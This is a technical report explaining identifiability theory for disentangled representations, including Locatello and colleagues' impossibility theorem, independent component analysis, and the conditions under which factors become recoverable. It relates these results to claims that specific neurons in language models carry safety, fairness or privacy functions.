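# Identifiability of disentangled representations and tests for separate safety-relevant units in neural networks

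## What it means for units to be separate and for factors to be identifiable

A representation is the set of internal numbers that a neural network computes from an input. In a disentangled representation, each part encodes one underlying property of the input. Identifiability is an older idea from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable when no alternative fits the available evidence equally well. Both ideas apply to research on the safety of language models, where researchers report that particular neurons, weights or directions handle fairness, privacy or the refusal of harmful requests. Such a claim implies that the network keeps these functions separate and that no other set of parts would have passed the same test.

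### Factors, representations and units

Researchers call the underlying properties factors. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) sets out the standard picture, in which data arise in two steps. Each factor first takes a value, and some process then turns those values into an observation, such as an image or a sentence. *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists six factors for Shapes3D, a collection of computer-drawn scenes used to test many methods: the size, shape and colour of an object, the colours of the wall and the floor, and the viewing angle.

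When no programmer has chosen the factors, the list of factors depends on the level of description. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) gives the example of an electrical circuit with a resistor. Temperature, resistance, current and voltage all affect the measurements, but two physical laws relate them, so only two of the four can vary freely. A list of all four is correct, and so is a list of only temperature and current. The problem is worse for requests to a language model, where "concerns a social group" could count as one factor or as a dozen, one for each kind of group.

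A unit is any part of a network to which someone assigns a role. The smallest is a weight, a single number in one of the matrices that training adjusts. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" to mean one coordinate of a layer's output, so a layer that outputs 4,096 numbers has 4,096 neurons. A direction is a weighted sum of neurons, such as 0.6 times one plus 0.8 times another. A learned feature comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train without labels to rewrite the neurons' values as a combination of a few active features from a large set. The largest unit in common use is a whole layer.

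Safety papers use the word "neuron" for different things. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a neuron is an entire row or column of a weight matrix. In *The Tug of War Within* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a neuron is a single weight in the matrix. Someone who compares one group's safety neurons with another's fairness neurons may be comparing objects that differ in size by a factor of thousands.

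Every choice of unit has drawbacks. Layers are few and easy to search, but each represents many things at once, and Mueller and colleagues note that interventions on whole layers often have side effects outside their target. Neurons can be tested one at a time, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, such as capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so that the concepts lie along directions that each involve many neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat superposition as unproven for large language models, partly because polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have more neurons than they need. Using directions as units avoids the problem of polysemantic neurons, but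 there are infinitely many directions. Researchers therefore have to train something extra to find one, such as a probe (a small classifier that predicts a property from the network's internal numbers), and what they find can depend on accidents of that training.

### What counts as disentangled

No formal definition of disentanglement is generally accepted. The usual intuition, in Locatello and colleagues' wording, is that a change in one factor should lead to a change in one part of the representation. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) distinguishes two properties this can mean. A representation is modular if each unit captures at most one factor, and compact if each factor is captured by only one unit. If two neurons both track an object's colour and a third tracks its size, the representation is modular but not compact. A representation in which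 one neuron tracks both colour and size is compact but not modular.

Most researchers who call a representation disentangled mean that it is modular, and the rest of this report uses the word in that sense. Compactness also matters for safety work. Modularity ensures that switching off a unit leaves the other factors intact, but the unit's own factor is fully removed only if the representation is also compact. If two neurons encode colour, for example, removing one leaves colour in the other. A third requirement, explicitness, is that the representation retain the relevant information about the factors. Without it, a network that ignored its input would count as perfectly modular.

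### Identifiability up to a class of changes

Evidence cannot be expected to determine a representation exactly. In a network with the common ReLU operation, which replaces negative values with zero, swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections leaves the computed function unchanged. So does doubling the weights that lead into a neuron and halving those that lead out. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) starts from this fact. Because the network's behaviour cannot show which version is the right one, researchers name a class of changes to ignore and ask whether the evidence determines everything else.

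In symbols, let *z* be the list of true factors, let *g* be the process that turns factors into an observation, and let *f* be the network's map from observations to representations. The composite *f*(*g*(*z*)) takes the factors to the representation directly. If this composite belongs to a class *G* of allowed changes, the network identifies the factors up to *G*. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues describe three standard classes and illustrate each with the circuit, whose factors are temperature *T*, resistance *R*, current *I* and voltage *V*:

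- Reordering and rescaling. The units might hold (2*T*, −*R*, 0.5*I*, 3*V*), in any order.
- A separate nonlinear change for each unit. The units might hold (tanh *T*, *R*³, ∛*I*, sinh *V*). Each function is invertible, so no information goes missing, and each unit still depends on one factor.
- Any invertible linear mixing. Every unit may now hold a weighted sum of all four quantities, provided that the factors can be worked back out from the units together. (A constant shift is allowed as well.)

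Whether these changes matter depends on how the representation will be used. Rescaling rarely matters. If each unit undergoes its own nonlinear change, a factor can still be switched off, but steering is harder because a nudge of fixed size moves the factor a lot in one part of its range and very little in another. Linear mixing defeats any method that relies on one unit at a time, though not a probe that can combine all the units. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021) accordingly reserves "disentanglement" for the stricter match, in which each coordinate of one representation corresponds to a single coordinate of the other.

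The best-known guarantee for language models is the weak, linear kind. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proved it for a broad family of models. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) explain that, with unlimited data and perfect training, a GPT-type model would learn the same last-layer representation every time, up to an unknown linear transformation. Real models roughly approximate this. When Nelson and colleagues compared two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the average mismatch was 0.219 of the width of the representation space after only reordering neurons, and 0.131 after applying the best linear map.

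Nelson and colleagues use "statistical identifiability" for agreement between training runs and "structural identifiability" for agreement between what a network learns and the real factors behind its data. A network could learn the same mixture of factors in every run, which would make it consistent even though it had separated none of them.

### Two networks with the same outputs

A network can mix factors linearly across its neurons without changing its outputs. Let factor *z*₁ be 1 if a request concerns a social group and 0 if not, and let *z*₂ be 1 if the request seeks personal data and 0 if not. Networks A and B each have two neurons, with values (*z*₁, *z*₂) in A and (*z*₁ + *z*₂, *z*₁ − *z*₂) in B. Both networks output a score for each factor. A copies its neurons straight to the output. B takes half the sum of its neurons for the social-group score and half their difference for the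 personal-data score, which gives *z*₁ and *z*₂ again. The two networks produce identical outputs on every request, so no test of behaviour could distinguish them.

Now set the first neuron of each network to zero. The table gives the pair of scores, social group first and personal data second.

| Request | Both networks intact | A, first neuron off | B, first neuron off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
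| Social group only | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (½, −½) |
| Personal data only | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−½, ½) |
| Both | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

Removing the first neuron from network A eliminates only the social-group score. Removing the first neuron from network B makes both scores wrong on every request where there was something to detect. If B's second neuron is removed instead, both scores become (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/2, so a request about a social group raises the personal-data score as much as the social-group score.

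However, B is entangled only at the level of individual neurons. The sum of its two neurons is a direction that depends on *z*₁ alone. Removing that direction leaves B's neurons with (*z*₂, −*z*₂), so the readout gives a social-group score of zero and leaves the personal-data score unchanged. Whether this network keeps the two factors apart therefore depends on whether the units are individual neurons or directions.

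Whether A and B are equivalent also depends on where the neurons are in the network. Barez and colleagues distinguish the residual stream from the blocks that apply ReLU or a similar function to every neuron separately. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output. No operation there treats individual neurons specially, so rotating the axes preserves the computation if the later weights rotate to match. Inside the blocks, the axes do matter. If B's neurons go through ReLU, the requests "neither", "personal data only" and "both" give 0, 1 and 2 on the first neuron and 0 on the second every time. The personal-data score would have to be 0, 1 and 1 for these requests, and no weighted sum of the two neurons can produce that. This gives somewhat more reason to look at single neurons inside such blocks than in the residual stream, though polysemantic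 neurons are common in the blocks too.

Someone who saw only unlabelled requests would be even less able to identify the factors than someone who saw the outputs. Locatello and colleagues proved that, without built-in assumptions, such data cannot rule out alternative representations that are completely entangled.

### Recovering factors and locating functions

Researchers often conflate the question of whether a learning method recovers the factors that generated the data with the question of which parts of a trained network do a given job. Identifiability theory developed around the first question, but most claims about safety neurons concern the second.

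The answers can differ in either direction. A network may have combined *z*₁ and *z*₂ into one internal signal, "sensitive request", and refuse whenever that signal is high. The data then have two factors while the network uses one, and a search for its privacy unit will find the same unit as a search for its fairness unit. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that the process a model has learned may differ from the one that produced the data. Conversely, a network may contain a factor but make little use of it. The same paper cites earlier experiments on BERT, an early language model, in which a probe could read parts of speech from the model's internal numbers with over 97% accuracy. When researchers removed the information that such probes use, the model predicted words about as well as before.

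Where a network does a particular job can be ambiguous even when the whole network is open to inspection and intervention. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found many sub-networks that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of what a given sub-network computed. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found that both matched the network perfectly under intervention, each in more than one place. Standard criteria therefore failed to single out either what the network was doing or where. Large language models have room for vastly more equally good explanations, and nobody can search them exhaustively.

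### Two senses of fairness and privacy

This literature uses "fairness" and "privacy" in two senses. The older sense concerns a sensitive attribute, a property of a person such as sex or identity that a system should not use or reveal. A common version of group fairness requires that a favourable outcome be equally probable for each group. Differential privacy requires that adding or removing one person's data not significantly change a model's output. Researchers studying disentanglement took up the same concern and asked whether a representation can confine the attribute to a few known units, so that a probe cannot detect it in the rest.

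The newer sense is about how a language model behaves. Qian and colleagues define a model's awareness of a concern as the share of relevant requests that it handles appropriately:

*r* = (number of appropriate responses) / (number of requests about the concern)

An appropriate response might avoid biased content or decline to disclose someone's social security number. A model that responds appropriately to 150 of 200 privacy requests has a privacy awareness of 0.75.

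Success in one sense is little evidence of success in the other. A model could refuse every request for personal data while its internal activations revealed each user's sex. The two can also conflict, since a model presumably has to represent that a question concerns a social group in order to respond well to it. A unit "for fairness" might encode a sensitive attribute or help the model respond decently, and evidence that it does the first is not evidence that it does the second.

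### Why separation is wanted

Separate units could let engineers change, monitor or delete one thing in a model without disturbing another. Barez and colleagues survey methods that edit a model's knowledge, steer its behaviour or monitor its internal state, all of which are easier to trust if the unit involved does only one job. Li and colleagues want to protect a model's safety behaviour. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, can weaken this behaviour even when the new data look harmless, so engineers would like to freeze the responsible parameters beforehand. One of their conditions for a meaningful safety region (a set of parameters said to carry that behaviour) is locality, which means that changes to the region should leave the model's other abilities alone.

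Such a plan can fail in Network B. If we freeze its first neuron and fine-tune the rest, both scores can still change, because each also depends on the second neuron.

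## The proofs that unlabelled data cannot single out separate factors

Statisticians were trying to recover hidden factors from data long before anyone used neural networks to do it. Their standard example is a party where several people talk at once and several microphones each record a different mixture of the voices. The task is to recover the separate voices from the recordings alone. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a case of the general problem, with the voices as the factors, the room and microphones as the process that generates the data, and no labels. The voices can usually be recovered if the process only adds them together in fixed proportions, but not if it could be any smooth, invertible function and the statistician knows nothing else about it.

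### Linear mixtures

In a linear mixture, *x* = *Az*, each observation is a weighted sum of the factors. Here *z* is the list of factors, *x* is the list of observations and *A* is a table of unknown weights. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) proposed searching for the linear transformation of *x* whose outputs are as close as possible to statistically independent, meaning that one output gives no information about the others. Independence is a stricter requirement than zero correlation, which the older method of principal component analysis already achieved.

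According to *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation*, Comon used an earlier theorem by Darmois and Skitovich to prove that the data determine *A* except for the order and scale of the factors. This is the strictest of the three kinds of identifiability described above.

The guarantee holds only if at most one factor has a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) and the factors don't outnumber the observed variables (Wang and Seigal, 2024, *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*). If the superposition hypothesis is right, language models violate the second condition, because they represent more concepts than they have neurons. Wang and Seigal derive a separate criterion for cases with more factors than observed variables.

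Gaussian factors cause trouble because of their symmetry. If two independent factors each follow the standard bell curve, their joint density is

*p*(*z*₁, *z*₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(*z*₁² + *z*₂²)/2).

The joint density of two independent standard Gaussian factors, *z*₁ and *z*₂, depends only on the distance from the centre, so their scatter plot is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives the new pair (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2 and (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2, which are also independent standard Gaussian variables and explain the data as well as the original pair. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) traces the problem back to classical factor analysis, where statisticians have known it for decades as factor rotation.

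Suppose instead that each factor is uniform, meaning equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The scatter plot is a filled square, and a 45-degree rotation turns it into a diamond. The coordinates of a point in the diamond are not independent, because a point at the far left or far right corner must be at middle height. Requiring independence therefore rules out the rotated pair. Sums of independent variables tend to look more Gaussian than the variables themselves, so many algorithms search for the directions in which the data look least Gaussian.

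### Nonlinear mixtures and the Darmois construction

Few processes of interest are linear. For example, rotating an object in a photograph changes thousands of pixels in ways that no weighted sum describes. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that if the mixing function is unrestricted, there are always infinitely many solutions, which differ by more than order and scale. Researchers usually cite their fuller 1999 version of this result.

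Behind the result is a recipe from the early 1950s by the mathematician Georges Darmois, which turns any two continuous variables into two independent ones:

*y*₁ = *P*(*X*₁ ≤ *x*₁)

*y*₂ = *P*(*X*₂ ≤ *x*₂ | *X*₁ = *x*₁)

Here *y*₁ is the share of all observations whose first coordinate is *x*₁ or less. Among the observations whose first coordinate equals *x*₁, *y*₂ is the share whose second coordinate is *x*₂ or less. Since *y*₂ is a rank within a group that shares the same first coordinate, it is uniform between 0 and 1 in every such group, so knowing *y*₁ gives no information about *y*₂. With more than two variables, we rank each new one among the observations that agree on all the earlier ones.

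The outputs are independent, but they need not be the original factors. Suppose that *z*₁ and *z*₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and that we observe their sum *x*₁ and their difference *x*₂. The factors (0.6, 0.2) then give the observation (0.8, 0.4). A sum of 0.8 or less occurs 32% of the time, so *y*₁ is 0.32. When the sum is 0.8, the difference is uniform between −0.8 and 0.8, and 0.4 is three quarters of the way through that range, so *y*₂ is 0.75. Lowering *z*₁ to 0.2 while keeping *z*₂ fixed changes the outputs to (0.08, 0.5), so a change in one factor changes both outputs.

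This mixture is linear and its factors are not Gaussian, so Comon's method would recover *z*₁ and *z*₂ from the same data. It succeeds because it considers only linear transformations. If we also allow nonlinear ones, the Darmois outputs are just as independent as *z*₁ and *z*₂.

In the example, *y*₁ is the first observation on a different scale. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that, if independence were the only requirement, any observed variable could count as one of the hidden factors. Starting from *x*₂ instead gives a different solution. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, point out that we can also transform the variables in any way before applying the recipe, which gives infinitely many more solutions. Requiring the factors to be non-Gaussian no longer helps, because we can transform each output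 separately to have any distribution we want.

Assuming that the factors are independent does rule out some descriptions of the data. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) gives the example of a ball on a playing field. We could record its position as two distances along the sides of the field, or as a distance and an angle from one point. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a rectangular field, the two distances are independent, but the distance and angle are not, because the greatest distances occur only at angles that point towards the corners. The assumption therefore rules out the second description, but it cannot single out the first from the infinitely many others whose numbers are also independent.

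### Theorem 1 of Locatello and colleagues

Hyvärinen and Pajunen had shown that the true factors have rivals. Locatello and colleagues showed how to construct rivals that are as entangled as possible, in the sense that every new coordinate depends on every original factor. Their Theorem 1 has the following content. (The paper writes *f* for the function *h*, but *f* already stands for the network's map here.)

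Let *d* > 1, and let *z* be a random list of *d* factors with distribution *P* and density *p*(*z*) = ∏ᵢ *p*(*z*ᵢ). Then there are infinitely many bijective functions *h* from supp(*z*) to supp(*z*) for which

- ∂*h*ᵢ(*u*)/∂*u*ⱼ ≠ 0 for all *i* and *j*, at almost every *u*, and
- *P*(*z* ≤ *u*) = *P*(*h*(*z*) ≤ *u*) for every *u* in supp(*z*).

The symbol ∏ᵢ means a product over all the factors. The factors are independent when their joint density equals the product of their separate densities. The support of *z*, written supp(*z*), is the set of values the factors can take, and *u* is a point in it. A bijective function pairs the points of two sets one to one, so *h* loses no information. The derivative ∂*h*ᵢ/∂*u*ⱼ is the rate at which new coordinate *i* changes as factor *j* changes and the others stay fixed. "Almost every" allows exceptions whose total probability is zero. The expression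 *z* ≤ *u* means that every factor is at or below the corresponding entry of *u*, so the second condition requires *z* and *h*(*z*) to have the same distribution.

The first condition describes complete entanglement, and the second makes the entangled version statistically indistinguishable from the original.

### The proof, with numbers

Gaussian factors already have such rivals, since any rotation will do. The proof extends this to other distributions by converting the factors to Gaussian form, rotating them there and converting them back:

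1. Replace each factor by its rank, *F*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ) = *P*(*z*ᵢ ≤ *u*ᵢ). The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Apply Φ⁻¹ to each rank, where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is at most *t*. The results are independent standard Gaussian variables.
3. Multiply the list by an orthogonal matrix *A* that has no zero entries. An orthogonal matrix performs a rotation or a reflection, so the list keeps its distribution.
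4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, one coordinate at a time.

As a single formula, with *F* and Φ acting on each coordinate separately, this is

*h*(*u*) = *F*⁻¹(Φ(*A* Φ⁻¹(*F*(*u*)))).

In this example, two independent factors are uniform between 0 and 1. Each factor already equals its own rank, so step 1 changes nothing. *A* is a rotation by 45 degrees, which sends (*a*, *b*) to ((*a* − *b*)/√2, (*a* + *b*)/√2). The table shows what the remaining steps do to three points.

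| Original factors | As Gaussian values | After rotation | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.5) | (1.28, 0) | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.82, 0.82) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.5, 0.9) | (0, 1.28) | (−0.91, 0.91) | (0.18, 0.82) |

Between the first and second rows, only the first factor changes, from 0.9 to 0.5, yet both new coordinates drop from 0.82 to 0.5. Between the second and third rows, only the second factor changes, and both new coordinates change again.

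The data nevertheless have the same distribution in both coordinate systems. Rotating the square directly would have produced the telltale diamond. The detour through the Gaussian cloud instead moves points around inside the square without crowding them together anywhere. We can check this near (0.9, 0.5), where the four derivatives are

∂*h*₁/∂*u*₁ = 1.07, ∂*h*₁/∂*u*₂ = −0.47, ∂*h*₂/∂*u*₁ = 1.07, ∂*h*₂/∂*u*₂ = 0.47.

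None of them is zero, so both new coordinates depend on both factors. Their determinant, 1.07 × 0.47 + 0.47 × 1.07, is 1 up to rounding. A small patch of the square therefore changes shape but keeps its area, so a uniform distribution stays uniform.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 treat each coordinate separately, so they only multiply the derivatives by positive numbers. The derivative of *h*ᵢ with respect to *u*ⱼ is therefore a positive number times *A*ᵢⱼ, and it is nonzero because *A* has no zero entries.

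Locatello and colleagues use reflections to show that infinitely many suitable matrices exist for any number of factors. For any α between 0 and 0.5, they form a vector *v* whose first entry is √α and other entries are all √((1 − α)/(*d* − 1)). The matrix *A* = *I* − 2*vv*ᵀ, where *I* is the identity matrix, is then orthogonal and has no zero entries. For two factors and α = 0.1, its rows are (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.6, −0.8). Every α gives a different matrix and therefore a different *h*.

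### Why a method that uses only the data must fail in one of two worlds

So far *h* has acted on the factors, which nobody observes. The generating process *g* turns these factors into data. Suppose *g* produces a picture from two numbers between 0 and 1, one for the colour of an object and one for the colour of the wall. We can describe the same pictures with the new coordinates *ẑ* = *h*(*z*) and a new process that first undoes *h* and then applies *g*. A picture with coordinates (0.9, 0.5) in the first model has coordinates (0.82, 0.82) in the second, and both models produce it equally often.

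Each model describes a possible world. In the first, the real factors are the object's colour and the wall's colour. In the second, they are the two coordinates of *ẑ*, and changing either one alters both colours. The second world seems contrived to us only because we already think of objects and walls as separate things.

A learning method that uses only unlabelled pictures receives the same input in both worlds, so it has no basis for giving different answers. If each unit of its representation follows one coordinate of *z*, each unit depends on both coordinates of *ẑ*, and the method fails in the second world. It fails in the first world if its units follow the coordinates of *ẑ* instead, and in both if they follow a third mixture. Locatello and colleagues therefore conclude that the representation must be entangled with respect to at least one of the two models.

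More unlabelled data would not help, because even an infinite collection of pictures would reveal exactly how often each picture occurs, and those frequencies are the same under both models. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with supervised learning, where simple methods such as nearest-neighbour classification converge on the right answer as labelled examples accumulate.

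Hyvärinen and colleagues illustrate the same kind of failure with a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so the coin lands heads about 69% of the time whether μ = 1 and σ = 2 or μ = 2 and σ = 4. A billion tosses would give a very precise estimate of the ratio but would not reveal μ.

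The problem is especially clear in the variational autoencoder (VAE), the basis of most methods for unsupervised disentanglement. In a VAE, one network compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, and another, the decoder, reconstructs the observation from that list. Designers usually assume the numbers follow independent standard Gaussian distributions. Khemakhem and colleagues point out that one can then rotate the list and cancel the rotation in the decoder's first layer. The model fits the data exactly as well as before, but its units now carry different mixtures of the original numbers.

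### The theorem's scope

Theorem 1 assumes independent factors, but real factors are often dependent, as hair length and gender are in photographs of people. Locatello and colleagues left this case open, though they expected a similar result to hold. Khemakhem and colleagues give the argument in a supplement to their paper. They use the Darmois recipe to turn the dependent factors into independent Gaussian variables, rotate these, and then run the recipe backwards. If *D* is the recipe and *M* the rotation, the new factors are *D*⁻¹(*M D*(*z*)). They have the same distribution as the originals, including the dependence, so dependence alone does not make the factors identifiable.

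The other important assumption is that the generating process is unrestricted. The second model needs a process that undoes *h* and then applies *g*, and the theorem holds only if that composite is allowed. The theorem therefore does not contradict Comon. If *g* is linear and the factors are uniform, *h* is nonlinear, so the composite is too, and someone who knows that the mixing is linear can reject it. If the factors are Gaussian, *h* is a rotation, so the composite stays linear and cannot be rejected in this way, which agrees with the older theory.

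Since *h* is generally curved, the factors are also harder to recover than in Network B, where a suitable weighted sum of neurons isolated each one. In the uniform example, no weighted sum of the two new coordinates gives back the first factor. No information is lost, because *h* is invertible, but recovering the factor takes a nonlinear function, and without labels nobody would know which function to use.

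"Completely entangled" can suggest more mixing than the theorem requires. The matrix for a one-degree rotation also has no zero entries, yet the new coordinates are almost identical to the old ones. Engineers could ignore the rivals if they were all like that. The result is serious because the same construction also permits a rotation by 45 degrees, and the data give no reason to prefer one rotation over the other.

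The theorem also requires a density, so it does not cover yes-or-no factors, such as whether a request seeks personal data, which are common in safety research. Unlabelled data sometimes cannot single out these factors either. If two independent properties each hold half the time, we can replace the first with "exactly one of the two holds", and all four combinations remain equally common. But if one property holds for 30% of requests and the other for 10%, the four combinations have frequencies of 3%, 27%, 7% and 63%. The only way to arrange these as two independent yes-or-no factors is the original one, apart from swapping the two factors or swapping yes and no. This exception is unlikely to be of much practical use, because real requests vary in many other respects.

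### Whether real data escape the theorem

Real data do not come from generating processes picked at random from all invertible functions. Photographs follow the laws of optics, and it would be strange if the true factors behind them were two mixtures of object colour and wall colour rather than the colours themselves. It is therefore fair to ask whether a theorem about arbitrary processes matters for real data.

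Locatello and colleagues accept much of this. They do not conclude that disentanglement is impossible in practice, and they note in their commentary that some models may naturally settle on *z* rather than on *h*(*z*). Such a tendency is an inductive bias, an assumption built into a method that makes it favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. They reply that a model needs a bias to arrive at a particular solution, and that this solution will be wrong unless the data have the matching structure. A bias towards *z* helps in the first of our two worlds but misleads in the second. Locatello and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state and investigate the bias they rely on, and began such an investigation themselves by training more than 12,000 models. In *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, Locatello (2021) recalls that the original aim after proving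 the theorem was to pinpoint the bias that made existing methods work.

*Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (2021) proposes that all the VAE-based methods succeed by exploiting the same accidental structure in the test images. When the researchers slightly altered the local correlations in the images, leaving the underlying factors intact, disentanglement scores fell drastically. This is good evidence for Locatello and colleagues' reply. The methods did have a useful bias, but it depended on how those images happened to look, not only on the underlying factors.

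In the most direct recent challenge, Simon and colleagues prove that unlabelled data identify the factors, even dependent ones, under certain conditions. The main condition is that each factor must move the observation in a direction at right angles to the directions in which the others move it. They present their results as overturning the belief that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. But the results are compatible with Theorem 1, which does not restrict how the factors generate the data, and Simon and colleagues themselves say that identification fails without further constraints.

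The main disagreement is over what counts as a factor. Simon and colleagues hold that factors must, by definition, change the image in directions at right angles to each other, which rules out any rival set that violates this condition. The definition is attractive because it excludes the strange second world, but it also excludes some ordinary factors. Most people would call the brightness of a lamp and the paleness of a wall separate factors, yet increasing either one lightens many of the same pixels, so their effects are not at right angles.

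## The added assumptions under which factors can be recovered

In Theorem 1, the entangled alternative *h*(*z*) fits unlabelled data as well as the true factors *z* because it has the same distribution and because the generating process can undo *h* before producing an observation. Each positive theorem removes one of these reasons. Some add information that would differ if *h*(*z*) were the true factors, and others restrict the generating process so that it cannot undo *h*.

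### A side variable that changes the factors

Khemakhem and colleagues record a second variable *u* with each observation, such as a class label or the time. In their model, the identifiable variational autoencoder, the factors are independent among observations that share the same *u*, and the density of each factor has the form

*p*(*z*ᵢ | *u*) ∝ *Q*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ) exp(*T*ᵢ₁(*z*ᵢ) λᵢ₁(*u*) + … + *T*ᵢₖ(*z*ᵢ) λᵢₖ(*u*)).

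The functions *Q* and *T* are fixed, and only the coefficients λ change with *u*. A Gaussian factor whose mean and variance both depend on *u* fits this form with *k* = 2, where the two functions *T* are *z* and *z*².

An alternative set of factors now has to satisfy the model's assumptions at every value of *u*, which a rotation of the true factors usually cannot do. Suppose two independent Gaussian factors, *z*₁ and *z*₂, both have variance 1 when *u* = 0, so rotating them by 45 degrees leaves them independent. If *z*₁ has variance 4 when *u* = 1 and *z*₂ still has variance 1, the rotated coordinates have a correlation of 0.6, which violates the assumption that the factors are independent given *u*.

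Some changes in *u* don't help. If both variances rise to 4 together, the cloud of points is still round, so the data still can't rule out a rotation. The same is true if *u* shifts only the means, because the cloud moves without changing shape. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that linear mixing remains possible when only the means change. Their main theorem therefore requires *nk* + 1 values of *u*, where *n* is the number of factors, and the coefficients must differ between these values in *nk* linearly independent ways. Two Gaussian factors with changing means and variances (*k* = 2) need five values, and ten such factors need 21. With some smoothness conditions, the data then determine the factors up to their order and a separate nonlinear change for each.

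This result is difficult to apply to text. The factors must be independent once *u* is known, which fails if requests about a social group are more likely to be for personal data, even among requests from the same source. Khemakhem and colleagues initially claimed that their result covered discrete observations, which would include words, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof.

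### Pairs and filtered datasets

Pairs of observations can also help distinguish the factors from mixtures of them. Suppose two requests differ only in whether they seek personal data. One neuron changes between them in Network A, whose neurons hold *z*₁ and *z*₂, but both change in Network B, whose neurons hold *z*₁ + *z*₂ and *z*₁ − *z*₂. If most pairs differ in few factors, we can look for the coordinates in which few numbers change.

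Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, apply this idea to language models. They collect pairs of texts that differ in several unknown factors but not all. One pair describes a "pretty pink round matte frame" and an ugly grey round metallic one, so three of the five factors change. They subtract one text's activations from the other's and train an autoencoder on the differences, limiting how many of its units are active on average. If activations depend linearly on the factors, everything the two texts share cancels out. The language model may then represent more factors than it has neurons, as long as the factors that vary within pairs don't outnumber the neurons.

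Without the limit on active units, this method recovers the changes only up to an invertible linear mixing. With the limit, only order and scale remain undetermined, provided that for any two factors, some pairs change one and leave the other fixed, and that the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

The condition on sizes matters because equal changes can cancel. If both factors change by exactly 1, *z*₁ − *z*₂ stays the same, so only one neuron changes in Network B while two change in Network A. When sizes are continuous, an exact cancellation has probability zero. But a yes-or-no factor can only change by 1 or −1, so a cancellation occurs every time both factors change. Network A then has fewer changing neurons on average only if more than half of the pairs differ in a single factor.

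Whole datasets can take the place of pairs. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, start with an unfiltered collection and filter it for certain factors, for instance by keeping mostly dark red objects. They treat a factor as a weighted sum ⟨*a*, *z*⟩ of hidden variables and assume that the filter makes Gaussian errors. For a filter on one factor,

ln *p*(*z* | filtered) − ln *p*(*z*) = −½*M*⟨*a*, *z*⟩² + *B*⟨*a*, *z*⟩ + constant,

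where *M* and *B* depend on the filter's precision and target value. The left side measures how much more common an observation becomes after filtering. The two datasets determine this quantity, so any rival model has to reproduce it, and the right side depends on *z* only through the factor in question. A rival that spreads redness over several coordinates in some curved way would generally give an expression of a different form.

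Rajendran and colleagues prove that *n* + 1 filtered datasets plus the unfiltered one (*n* + 2 in total) are typically enough to recover *n* factors up to order, scale and a constant shift. The filters must vary enough, and for any two factors there must be a dataset filtered for one and not the other. Khemakhem and colleagues' proof technique would require 2*n* + 1 datasets here. Methods that reconstruct the whole generating process usually need about as many datasets as there are hidden variables. To recover five factors from a process with 1,000 hidden variables, Rajendran and colleagues' method needs seven datasets instead of about 1,000, but it recovers nothing else about the process.

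Filtering is weaker than intervening because it can change other factors too. Selecting photographs of people with long hair also raises the share of women, whereas an intervention would lengthen the hair of a person in a photograph and leave everything else alone. The theorem still holds under filtering because the formula above involves only the filtered factor, regardless of how the factors are related in the unfiltered data.

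### Restrictions on the generating process

Without extra data, the alternative is to assume more about how factors produce observations. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) defines factors by what they do to an observation and places almost no restriction on their distribution. Its strictest condition is that no two factors affect the same pixel. Suppose an image contains only an object and the wall behind it, and the factors are their two colours. Each pixel then depends on one factor. In the rival model, every coordinate changes both colours, so the coordinates share every pixel. A learner that requires separate sets of pixels can reject that model.

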